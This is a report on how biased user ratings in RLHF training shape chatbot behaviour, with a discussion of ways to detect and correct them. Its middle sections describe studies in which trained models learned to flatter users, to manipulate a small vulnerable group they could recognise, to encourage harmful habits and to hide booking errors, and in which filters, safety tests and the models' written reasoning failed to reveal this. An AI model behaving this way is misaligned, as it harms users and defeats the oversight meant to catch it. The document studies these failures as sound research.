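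Modelling β matters most when some raters are very unreliable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons in which 4,091 crowdworkers judged which of two faces was older. The organisers had already removed workers who failed obvious comparisons, and adding β raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The researchers then added artificial raters who guessed, always picked the same side or deliberately chose wrongly. As these grew to 44% of all raters, the plain Bradley-Terry ranking became much worse, while rankings that used β worsened less. The added raters made as many comparisons as the original workers, but most chatbot users rate far less, which leaves little evidence about any one user's β.

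Raters seem to range continuously from good to bad. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a range, rather than two separate groups, when they measured how inconsistently people judged the harmfulness of similar content. This favours a graded parameter like β over all-or-nothing labels such as "guesser" and "careful rater". But β gives each rater one value across all subjects, and Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. The eight-year-old who loves Pokémon, for example, would need one β for Pokémon and another for medicine.

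β also has no absolute scale, because doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Developers need some fixed reference to estimate it, and the section on detecting and correcting uncritical ratings covers how they do this.

A more serious limitation is that β can only stretch, shrink or reverse a rater's view of the reward gaps. It cannot describe a rater who always picks the more confident answer, and who therefore seems very reliable when that answer is right and worse than chance when it is wrong.

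### When raters share a bias

Suppose that a share p of raters always pick the more confident answer, and that everyone else picks the accurate one with probability q. In a comparison where the more confident answer is wrong, its share of the choices is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is above one half when:

p > 1 − 1/(2q)

If the other raters are right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the wrong answer wins once more than 37.5% of raters go by how confident an answer sounds. If the others are right only 60% of the time, 17% is enough. The biased raters can be a minority because the other raters' mistakes add to the wrong answer's votes.

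The next table shows how often the accurate answer wins when half of the raters guess and when half pick the more confident answer. In both cases, the other half pick the accurate answer 80% of the time.

| Half of the raters | Accurate answer is more confident | Accurate answer is less confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | 65% | 65% |
| Pick the more confident answer | 90% | 40% |

If the accurate answer is the more confident one in 73% of comparisons, as with the well-calibrated chatbot in the previous section, the biased crowd is right in about 77% of all its choices, compared with 65% for the half-guessing crowd. A developer who checked only the overall share of correct labels would prefer the biased crowd. But with enough data, a reward model trained on the half-guessing crowd's labels would rank the accurate answer higher whether or not it was the more confident one, while a model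 trained on the biased crowd's labels would rank confident falsehoods above hesitant truths.

More data makes this worse in one respect. In a small sample, the hesitant true answer might win by luck, but in a very large one it will almost certainly get about 40% of the votes and a lower reward. Majority voting also increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead. If a company takes the majority choice of five raters, the half-guessing crowd's accuracy rises from 65% to 76%, but in comparisons where the confident answer is wrong, the biased crowd's error rate rises from 60% to 68%. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training then treats a 3–2 vote just like a 5–0 vote.

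*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If 20% of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to favour some kind of answer, that kind of answer is chosen 3 percentage points more often overall, however many labels the company collects. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. But training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a λ of 0.1, the added 0.12 more than triples the odds.

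Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, the 1,000 raters provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average bias, but it makes the results less certain than the number of raters suggests. The numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots.

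A shared bias can reverse the ranking even if nobody ignores accuracy altogether. Suppose all raters choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Half of them can also judge accuracy, which adds 1.39 to the reward they give an answer, and the other half cannot. Given a warm, wrong answer and a cool, accurate one, raters who can judge accuracy choose the accurate answer 60% of the time, and those who can't choose it only 27% of the time. The warm, wrong answer therefore gets about 57% of the votes. Assuming that people who can't judge accuracy favor warmth may be more realistic than assuming they choose at random.

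In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a similar bias, towards answers that agree with a user's false belief. They average the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. With unlimited data, and if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

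Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to lopsided results. For example, when comparing ten agreeing answers with the same correction, raters might prefer nine of the answers 60% of the time, but find the tenth so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The absurd answer outweighs the other nine, so the correction has the higher reward on average. But the nine subtler answers still score above the correction, and strong enough training could favour them.

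Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Raters' bias may explain some of this, but a reward model may also fail to identify the right answer, and the test does not separate the two causes.

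They suggest, but have not tested, that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater who shares the false belief may mistake agreement for accuracy. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are especially prone to this bias, since users nearly always rate answers to their own questions. An independent rater might at least have different false beliefs.

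Far fewer experiments have tested shared bias than random noise. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to predict people's scores from those of several AI judges, and then corrupted some of the human scores. The predictions held up reasonably well against random noise, but worsened more when the corruption made raters' scores consistently too high or too low, or limited them to part of the scale. The experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested what the paper calls systematic noise, which did almost no harm even when it affected every label. But that noise moved each label one step up or down with equal probability, so most of it cancelled out, and the result is little evidence about the effect of raters who all lean the same way.

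### When the reward model can recognise a group

So far, p has been the biased share of all raters. But the reward model takes the prompt as input, and prompts often show who is asking. A child may mention her teacher, and an adult learning the language may make mistakes typical of learners. If the reward model can distinguish a group by such clues, it can fit that group's ratings separately.

Yes-saying is less of a problem if the prompt shows that a child is asking, because the reward model can then attribute the high approval to the prompt instead of to cheerful answers, and the offset cancels out again.

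When the raters in a group share a bias, a reward model that recognises the group gives it worse results. Suppose children leave 5% of all ratings, and half of them always pick the more confident answer, compared with 10% of adults. Everyone else is right 80% of the time. When the more confident answer is wrong, it wins 60% of the children's votes and 28% of the adults', or about 30% overall. A reward model that cannot tell the groups apart therefore ranks the answers correctly for everybody, while one that recognises children gives the wrong answer the higher reward whenever a child is asking. This happens once more than 37.5% of the children always pick the more confident answer, whether children are 5% of users or 50%.

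Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, the wrong answer wins on any type of prompt that gets more than 69% of its ratings from children. Children leave 5% of all ratings, so to pass that threshold a prompt would need a clue, or a combination of clues, about 42 times as common in children's rated prompts as in adults'. "My teacher says I have to write about chapter six" might be enough. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, described in the next section, a model learned to single out vulnerable users who made up only 2% of all users.

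Collecting more ratings from adults would therefore help mainly with prompts that could have come from either an adult or a child. On prompts that clearly come from children, a reward model with enough data would still learn the children's preference for the confident answer.

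## What models learn to do when trained on such ratings

In the previous section's calculation, users get worse answers when a reward model can recognise their group and enough of the group shares a bias. Researchers have produced a similar effect in language models, but only with simulated users. Evidence from live products is harder to interpret because companies combine users' ratings with other signals and publish few details.

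### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated ratings over repeated rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model chatted with users played by other language models, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that learns from single ratings, and used the new version in the next round.

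They chose four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the trained model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as to keep gambling | Encouraged the habit and left out its consequences |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Hearing nothing about an error they could not see | Claimed the booking had worked, ignored the error or talked the user out of booking |
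| Advice on trying something risky | Good experiences after taking the risk | Played down the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, all the simulated users rated like this. Before training, the model behaved well apart from some of its advice about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever, compared it to a temporary loan and advised her to watch the stock levels so that nobody would notice.

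The model had no instructions to do any of this. Its answers varied at random, and Williams and colleagues think KTO reinforced small differences that earned some ordinary answers slightly better ratings. The booking result matches Lang and colleagues' calculation about an assistant that hides errors. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

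### How the model singled out 2% of users

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so in the therapy setting the researchers divided users into a minority who rated such encouragement highly and a majority who preferred sound advice. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the trained model encouraged harmful habits in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

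It could do this because each conversation began with a short profile of the user, similar to the notes that some chatbots keep from earlier chats. The profile listed traits such as age, job and character, and described users in the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Encouragement earned high ratings after one kind of profile and low ratings after the other, so training pushed the model to give it only after the first kind.

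The clue did not have to be about gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and the researchers changed what distinguished them:

- When those users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to exploit the difference faster than it had with gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful.
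- When there was no profile and the users' messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled after one message but managed easily after two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

The last result means that some users got harmful advice because they resembled people who had rewarded it. Likewise, a ten-year-old who rates carefully could get invented chapters because other children liked them.

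User ratings make this kind of targeting easier than paid ratings do. A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's prompt, so the model has no information about who will rate its answer unless the rater also wrote the prompt.

The way the researchers selected examples may also have increased the minority's influence, because only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up. If users in the 2% gave the highest ratings, their conversations could make up nearly a third of the positive examples. Real ratings may overrepresent strong reactions in a similar way, but they are much rarer. If users rated 0.6% of turns, as the developers in Google's study did, a group responsible for 2% of turns would leave only 12 ratings per 100,000 turns. That is probably too few to affect a small product, but a chatbot with a billion turns would collect 120,000 ratings from the group.

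### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix standard safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on general safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone.

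The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter mostly missed this behaviour, although the researchers had shown it the booking errors and told it that hiding them counted as deception.

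Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal much either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the scores of the model that had learned to exploit 2% of users did not differ from the original's at all. A general test will miss such behaviour if its prompts don't contain the clues that trigger it.

The researchers also asked one of the trained models to reason privately before answering. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning, and because of it, reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model was deliberately manipulating anyone.

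The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The booking tool always failed, and the risky choices usually turned out well, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Apart from the safety data, they trained only on users' ratings, while companies usually combine ratings with other rewards. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones might be better at resisting bad ratings or at recognising who gives them. Wen and colleagues' study of paid evaluators provides some supporting evidence from real people, subject to the objections described earlier.

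### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

The best-known case in a live product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user also increased it.

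Users' reactions also helped the update pass its final checks. Before a release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares figures such as their thumbs up and thumbs down. These users seemed to like the update, and the company's automatic tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive reaction.

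This check had the same weakness as the training. If users give more thumbs up to agreeable answers, a model trained on those ratings will become more agreeable, and users who try it will give it more thumbs up. An independent test needs another measure of quality, such as the accuracy of the answers or the judgement of people who aren't being flattered.

User feedback still had some value. OpenAI said that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it monitored in the two days before it decided to act. The few users in a trial may like flattery that a much larger public soon complains about.

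OpenAI's account is valuable because the company could examine its own training and was admitting a mistake. But the account gives no figures and does not describe a version of the update without the thumbs signal. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback in general. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, or whether some groups of users contributed more than others.

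### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

In a more controlled comparison published by Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to the reward model for hearts. All three also used rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

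| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts from users, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts. The margin of error for the smaller gain is wide, from about 1% to 19%, but the larger gain is clearly not due to chance. Hearts remained very rare, rising from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

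The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye.

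Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last one. These percentages are hard to interpret because, as the first section explained, only gaps between rewards are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means the helpfulness reward model predicts that raters would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. For the middle version, the figure is about 52%. Both losses are fairly small for a single answer, but helpfulness fell consistently as the weight on hearts increased.

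The metrics published for the three versions do not include accuracy, which is an important gap because the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The separate helpfulness reward may have limited any damage to accuracy, but it relied on raters who could miss errors.

Meta's model learned to say unneeded goodbyes, which are a nuisance but far less harmful than the encouragement of addiction in the simulated therapy sessions. But both models learned to produce something that went with high ratings, whether or not it helped the user. Meta found the goodbyes by reading conversations and looking for visible changes across all users. Harmful advice to a small group would have been much harder to find that way.

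Companies also have a commercial reason to train on hearts. Han and colleagues chose them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

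### Which Claude conversations get a thumbs up

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations can show what training on such ratings would reward. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations for three risks. The first was that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that government agents were following them. The second was that the user would leave moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner was "toxic". The third was that the user would hand over personal decisions to Claude, for example by sending messages it wrote without changing them.

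Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. This was consistent across topics.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not really theirs. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs of these last two harms often included regret. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has adopted a false belief thinks the answer was right. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harms that users notice.

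In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, only 0.076% had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds. Claude risked distorting beliefs mainly by agreeing with what users already thought, and much less often by inventing facts. Most of these users were actively looking for confirmation.

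These are correlations, and the extra approval may have other causes. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Many of the risky conversations described in the paper lasted dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's answers rarely stay that long. Some users may also have been rating the comfort they felt or a well-written message.

The paper's closest measure of deference is how far users treated Claude as an authority. In some milder cases, users told Claude that it was the expert on something. In severe ones, they said they submitted to its wisdom or asked its permission for everyday decisions. Most of these users treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but some addressed it as a master, a god or a parent. The more strongly users deferred, the more often their conversations carried one of the three risks, and the more often those risky conversations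 showed signs of actual harm. Of the four characteristics the researchers studied, treating Claude as an authority and emotional attachment had the strongest links with signs of harm.

Deference may not have caused the harm, since a person in a crisis may be both more deferential and easier to mislead. The comparison of approval rates covers the three risks and signs of harm but does not separate out users who treated Claude as an authority, so it does not show whether deferential users give more thumbs up.

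### A standard reward model on 360 prompts

If users are more likely to give a thumbs up to risky conversations, a reward model trained only on those ratings would probably favour such conversations too. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the same was true of a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model wrote 3,600 test conversations in which a user asked for things like confirmation of a belief or a decision about their life. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce a risky answer.

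Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model labelled each answer as risky or not. The researchers had the reward model choose the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of risky answers among its choices changed little as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model favoured them.

This is good evidence that a company can use human feedback without strongly encouraging such behaviour. It also suggests that approval rates from raw thumbs ratings poorly predict what a broader reward model will learn. But the reward model did not discourage risky answers either, so selecting the answers it scored highest left the existing problem about the same.

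The test was also milder than real training. Choosing among 32 answers can only select something Claude would already write, while many rounds of training can produce behaviour that was rare or absent at the start, as happened with the simulated users. The prompts were artificial, and the labels were noisy. The labelling model sometimes gave different labels to answers with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

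### How people rate flattering advice

To find out whether sycophancy raises an answer's ratings, researchers have to vary the answer and keep everything else the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged that the person was in the wrong. They read advice that either took their side or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to either endorse their behaviour or disapprove of it.

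People rated the sycophantic advice as 9% to 15% better in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to come back for similar advice. In the live chats, they rated its quality about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The same advice made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice.

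Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. It only repeated their own side of the story, but they took this for an outside opinion. In one experiment, the advice influenced people more if they saw the adviser as more objective. The advice had about the same influence whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a person, and a warmer tone did not significantly change how right people felt. The preference for sycophantic advice did not depend significantly on the personal characteristics the researchers measured.

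Because the experiments were randomised, they support a causal explanation for at least part of the high approval in the Claude data. They compared flattery with disapproval, though, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. People might give higher ratings to a tactful answer that raised the other person's point of view than to the blunt disapproval tested here.

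Half a point may seem small, but this is a shared bias, so collecting more ratings would not remove it.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Models have remained sycophantic since the ChatGPT episode, but the measured rate depends heavily on the test. Older tests often check whether a model changes a factual answer to match the user's opinion. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that on probes of an older type, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had sycophancy rates of at most 6.7%, and usually zero. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes accepting a user's one-sided account of a dispute, Haiku 4.5 was still sycophantic on half of the prompts, but there were only ten, so the exact figure means little.

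Models can also give good advice at first, then worse advice under pressure. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested four models on a dementia-care practice that can involve deceiving patients. Their answers earned up to seven points for things like mentioning the risks of deception or suggesting an honest alternative.

| Model | First prompt | Prompt with the most social pressure |
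| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

All four models gave worse advice under the most pressure, although their advice did not worsen steadily as the pressure increased. Under the most pressure, Mistral Large mostly helped plan the practice without raising any concerns. A family carer with little medical knowledge could easily find such an answer more helpful than a cautious one.

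Newer models are not consistently less sycophantic than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, which was not significantly different from the 2.0 score.

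Developers have had more success with factual questions, probably because they can check automatically whether a model has abandoned a correct answer. They have no correct answer to check against when a user asks about a family argument. These tests do not show where the remaining sycophancy comes from. Ratings are one plausible source, but models may also learn to be agreeable from their pretraining text. The named models date from mid-2026 at the latest, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

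### Children and low-literacy adults

None of these studies reports separate results for children or adults with low literacy. Williams and colleagues simulated all their users. OpenAI did not say who gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in its update, and Meta broke down its results by type of conversation. Sharma and colleagues classified conversations by what happened in them and did not measure users' age or reading ability. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were fluent in English, lived in the United States and had an average age of 38.

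Children and low-literacy adults probably share the preference for flattery, since it appeared so widely among other people, but it is unknown whether theirs is stronger. Cheng and colleagues found no group that clearly preferred flattery more, but their sample could not show differences between adults and children. A child might also care less than an adult about being told she was right, and more about getting a quick homework answer.

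An effect on a small group could easily go unnoticed in results for all users combined. Suppose children ask 5% of the questions a chatbot gets, and a new version is 20 percentage points less accurate on those questions. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

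## Detecting uncritical ratings and correcting for them

To find out which thumbs up came from people who judged the answer, a company has to collect extra data, such as replies to a reworded question or ratings of answers whose quality it already knows. Rewording the question is the easiest change but helps with only part of the problem.

### Naming the alternatives

A user can agree with the statement "This answer was accurate" without thinking. The question "Was this answer accurate, partly accurate or wrong?" gives her no statement to agree with, so she has to pick a verdict. Survey researchers call a question item-specific when its options name the possible verdicts.

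*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) makes the main case for item-specific questions. The researchers point out that disagreement is ambiguous. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy all the time. In the European Social Survey, people in 14 countries answered questions about doctors in both formats, about an hour apart. The researchers estimated each question's quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that came from people's opinions rather than from random error or the format.

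| Question about doctors | Item-specific | Agree-disagree, statement with "usually" | Agree-disagree, statement with "rarely" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do they treat patients as equals? | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Do they discuss a treatment before deciding on it? | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Do they keep the whole truth from patients? | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Item-specific options worked much better on the first two questions but not on the last. Saris and colleagues think this is because patients don't know what their doctors leave out. Likewise, better options would not help the girl who hasn't read chapter six tell whether the chatbot made something up.

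Other researchers have found no advantage to item-specific questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) compared them with agree-disagree questions in the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they can influence politics. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree-disagree questions do little harm or item-specific ones don't prevent it.

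*Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) compared agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones in interviews with 64 people. It found the agree-disagree version more reliable and neither version more valid. Higher reliability isn't necessarily a good sign, because someone who agrees with everything answers very consistently. The item-specific questions seemed to make people think harder, but on some of them people also favoured the last option.

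A Swedish experiment even found more support for proposals when the questions were item-specific. Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, asked 4,444 members of an online panel about ten political proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.53 with item-specific options and 0.38 with agree-disagree ones. The design of the scales may explain this. For example, one proposal was to shrink the public sector. People who wanted it to stay the same size could choose a midpoint worth 0.5 on the item-specific scale, but would probably choose "do not agree at all", worth 0, on the agree-disagree scale.

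Wessman also asked some people about two proposals and their opposites. Only 14 people, less than 1% in either format, gave the strongest possible approval to both a proposal and its opposite. That suggests little acquiescence in Sweden, although the count leaves out anyone who mildly agreed with both. The item-specific answers matched related facts about people, such as their political leanings, slightly better than answers in the other format did.

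*Are self-description scales better than agree/disagree scales?* (Timbrook, Smyth and Olson, 2021) reports on a mail survey, run from Nebraska, that tested an alternative to agree-disagree scales. People read a statement such as "I consider myself a leader" and said how well it described them, from "completely" to "not at all". *Tipping scales* (Schrage, 2021), a university news article about the study, reports that 1,002 people returned the survey, about half with this scale and half with an agree-disagree one. The new scale lowered the average score on half of the positive statements. People who used it also varied their answers more and repeated the same option less.

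On negative statements, the average fell much further. Timbrook and colleagues suggest this was because the new scale has only one negative option, "not at all", while the agree-disagree scale has two. They recommend the new scale only for positive statements that people feel no social pressure to endorse.

None of these researchers tested chatbot ratings, but their results suggest how to design a rating screen. A company could replace "Was this helpful?" with "Did this answer your question?" and offer "fully", "mostly", "only a little" and "not at all". Unlike the Nebraska scale, that gives users as many unfavourable options as favourable ones. The company could reverse the order of the options for a random half of users, since some people favour the last one. If it compares two versions of the question, it should keep everything else on the screen the same, which was not done in Sweden.

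A question about accuracy also needs an "I can't tell" option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

The gain over thumbs ratings would probably be smaller than the best survey results, because thumbs up and thumbs down already mean "good" and "bad". That makes them closer to item-specific options than to "agree" and "disagree".

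### Subtracting the yes-sayers

A company can also leave the yes-saying in and estimate its size. Suppose it asks a random half of its users whether an answer helped, and 88% say yes. It asks the other half whether something was wrong with the answer, and 52% say yes. The acquiescence rate is:

a = 0.88 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.40

The approval rate among everyone else is then:

p = (0.88 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 80%

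Counting only the users who said no gives the same result. People who say yes to everything never say no, so every no comes from someone who judged the answer. In one half of the users, 48% said no, nothing was wrong, and in the other half, 12% said no, the answer had not helped. Favourable responses therefore make up 48 of every 60 noes, or 80%.

This correction can change which product looks better. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a children's version and an adult version, the children approved of 85% of the answers they received and had an acquiescence rate of 0.7. The adults approved of 55% and had an acquiescence rate of 0.1. After the correction, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, which matches the true share of good answers in each version.

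The estimate needs a lot of ratings. With 1,000 users in each half, the margin of error on the 80% is about 3 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 9. A company could therefore correct the approval rate of a whole version or a popular topic, but rarely that of a single answer. It could not correct an individual user's rating, because the method doesn't identify the yes-sayers.

The estimate also depends on how the two questions are worded. An answer can help and still have something wrong with it, so some users might honestly say yes to both. If a fifth of those who judge did so, the same percentages would mean an acquiescence rate of 0.25 instead of 0.40. "Did it help?" and "Did it fail to help?" are closer to exact opposites, though Saris and colleagues cite evidence that even positive and negative versions of the same statement aren't always exact opposites.

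Corrections can also change how ratings relate to other answers. If a company asks users to agree or disagree that they trust the chatbot and that its answer was accurate, people who tend to agree with any statement will agree with both, making trust and accuracy ratings look more closely related than they are. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests of such relationships between political and psychological attitudes. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what a statement says, could severely distort these relationships and sometimes turned a positive one negative or the reverse. The corrected results also depended on the correction method, so a company should check whether its conclusion holds under more than one.

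Even a perfect correction would not show whether the 80% were right to approve. The girl's father would say that the chatbot's reply helped and that nothing was wrong with it, so the formula would count him as a satisfied user.

It also misses deference. A user who wants to please the company will say that the answer helped and that nothing was wrong, since both replies are favourable. If a quarter of the users who aren't yes-sayers deferred in this way, the approval rate among the rest would be 73%, not 80%.

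### Planted answers and repeated questions

Companies can check individual raters by mixing in comparisons whose right answer they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test with 90 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each worker judged nine comparisons, two of them planted, and earned a bonus for getting both planted ones right. Workers who earned the bonus were also more accurate on the other seven. Half of the workers got realistic planted comparisons, and half got "instructed" ones, a type of attention check that usually tells people which option to pick. The realistic ones identified the accurate workers better.

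Two planted comparisons are too few to judge one person. A worker who guesses will get both right 25% of the time, and a worker who is right 80% of the time will get at least one wrong 36% of the time. With 20 planted comparisons and a pass mark of 14, about 6% of guessers and 91% of workers with 80% accuracy would pass.

The choice of planted comparisons matters as much as the number. Someone who always picks the more confident answer will pass easily if the accurate answer is usually the more confident one. The company needs planted comparisons of both kinds, as well as some ordinary comparisons that it shows twice with the two answers in swapped positions. Four simple raters would get these results:

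| Rater | Right when the accurate answer is more confident | Right when it is less confident | Contradicts themselves on a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges accuracy, with random slips | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the more confident answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Repeating comparisons with the answers in swapped order easily exposes the rater who always picks the first answer. But the rater who picks the more confident-sounding answer looks like the best of the four on this test. Only planted comparisons in which the right answer sounds hesitant show that this rater is not the best.

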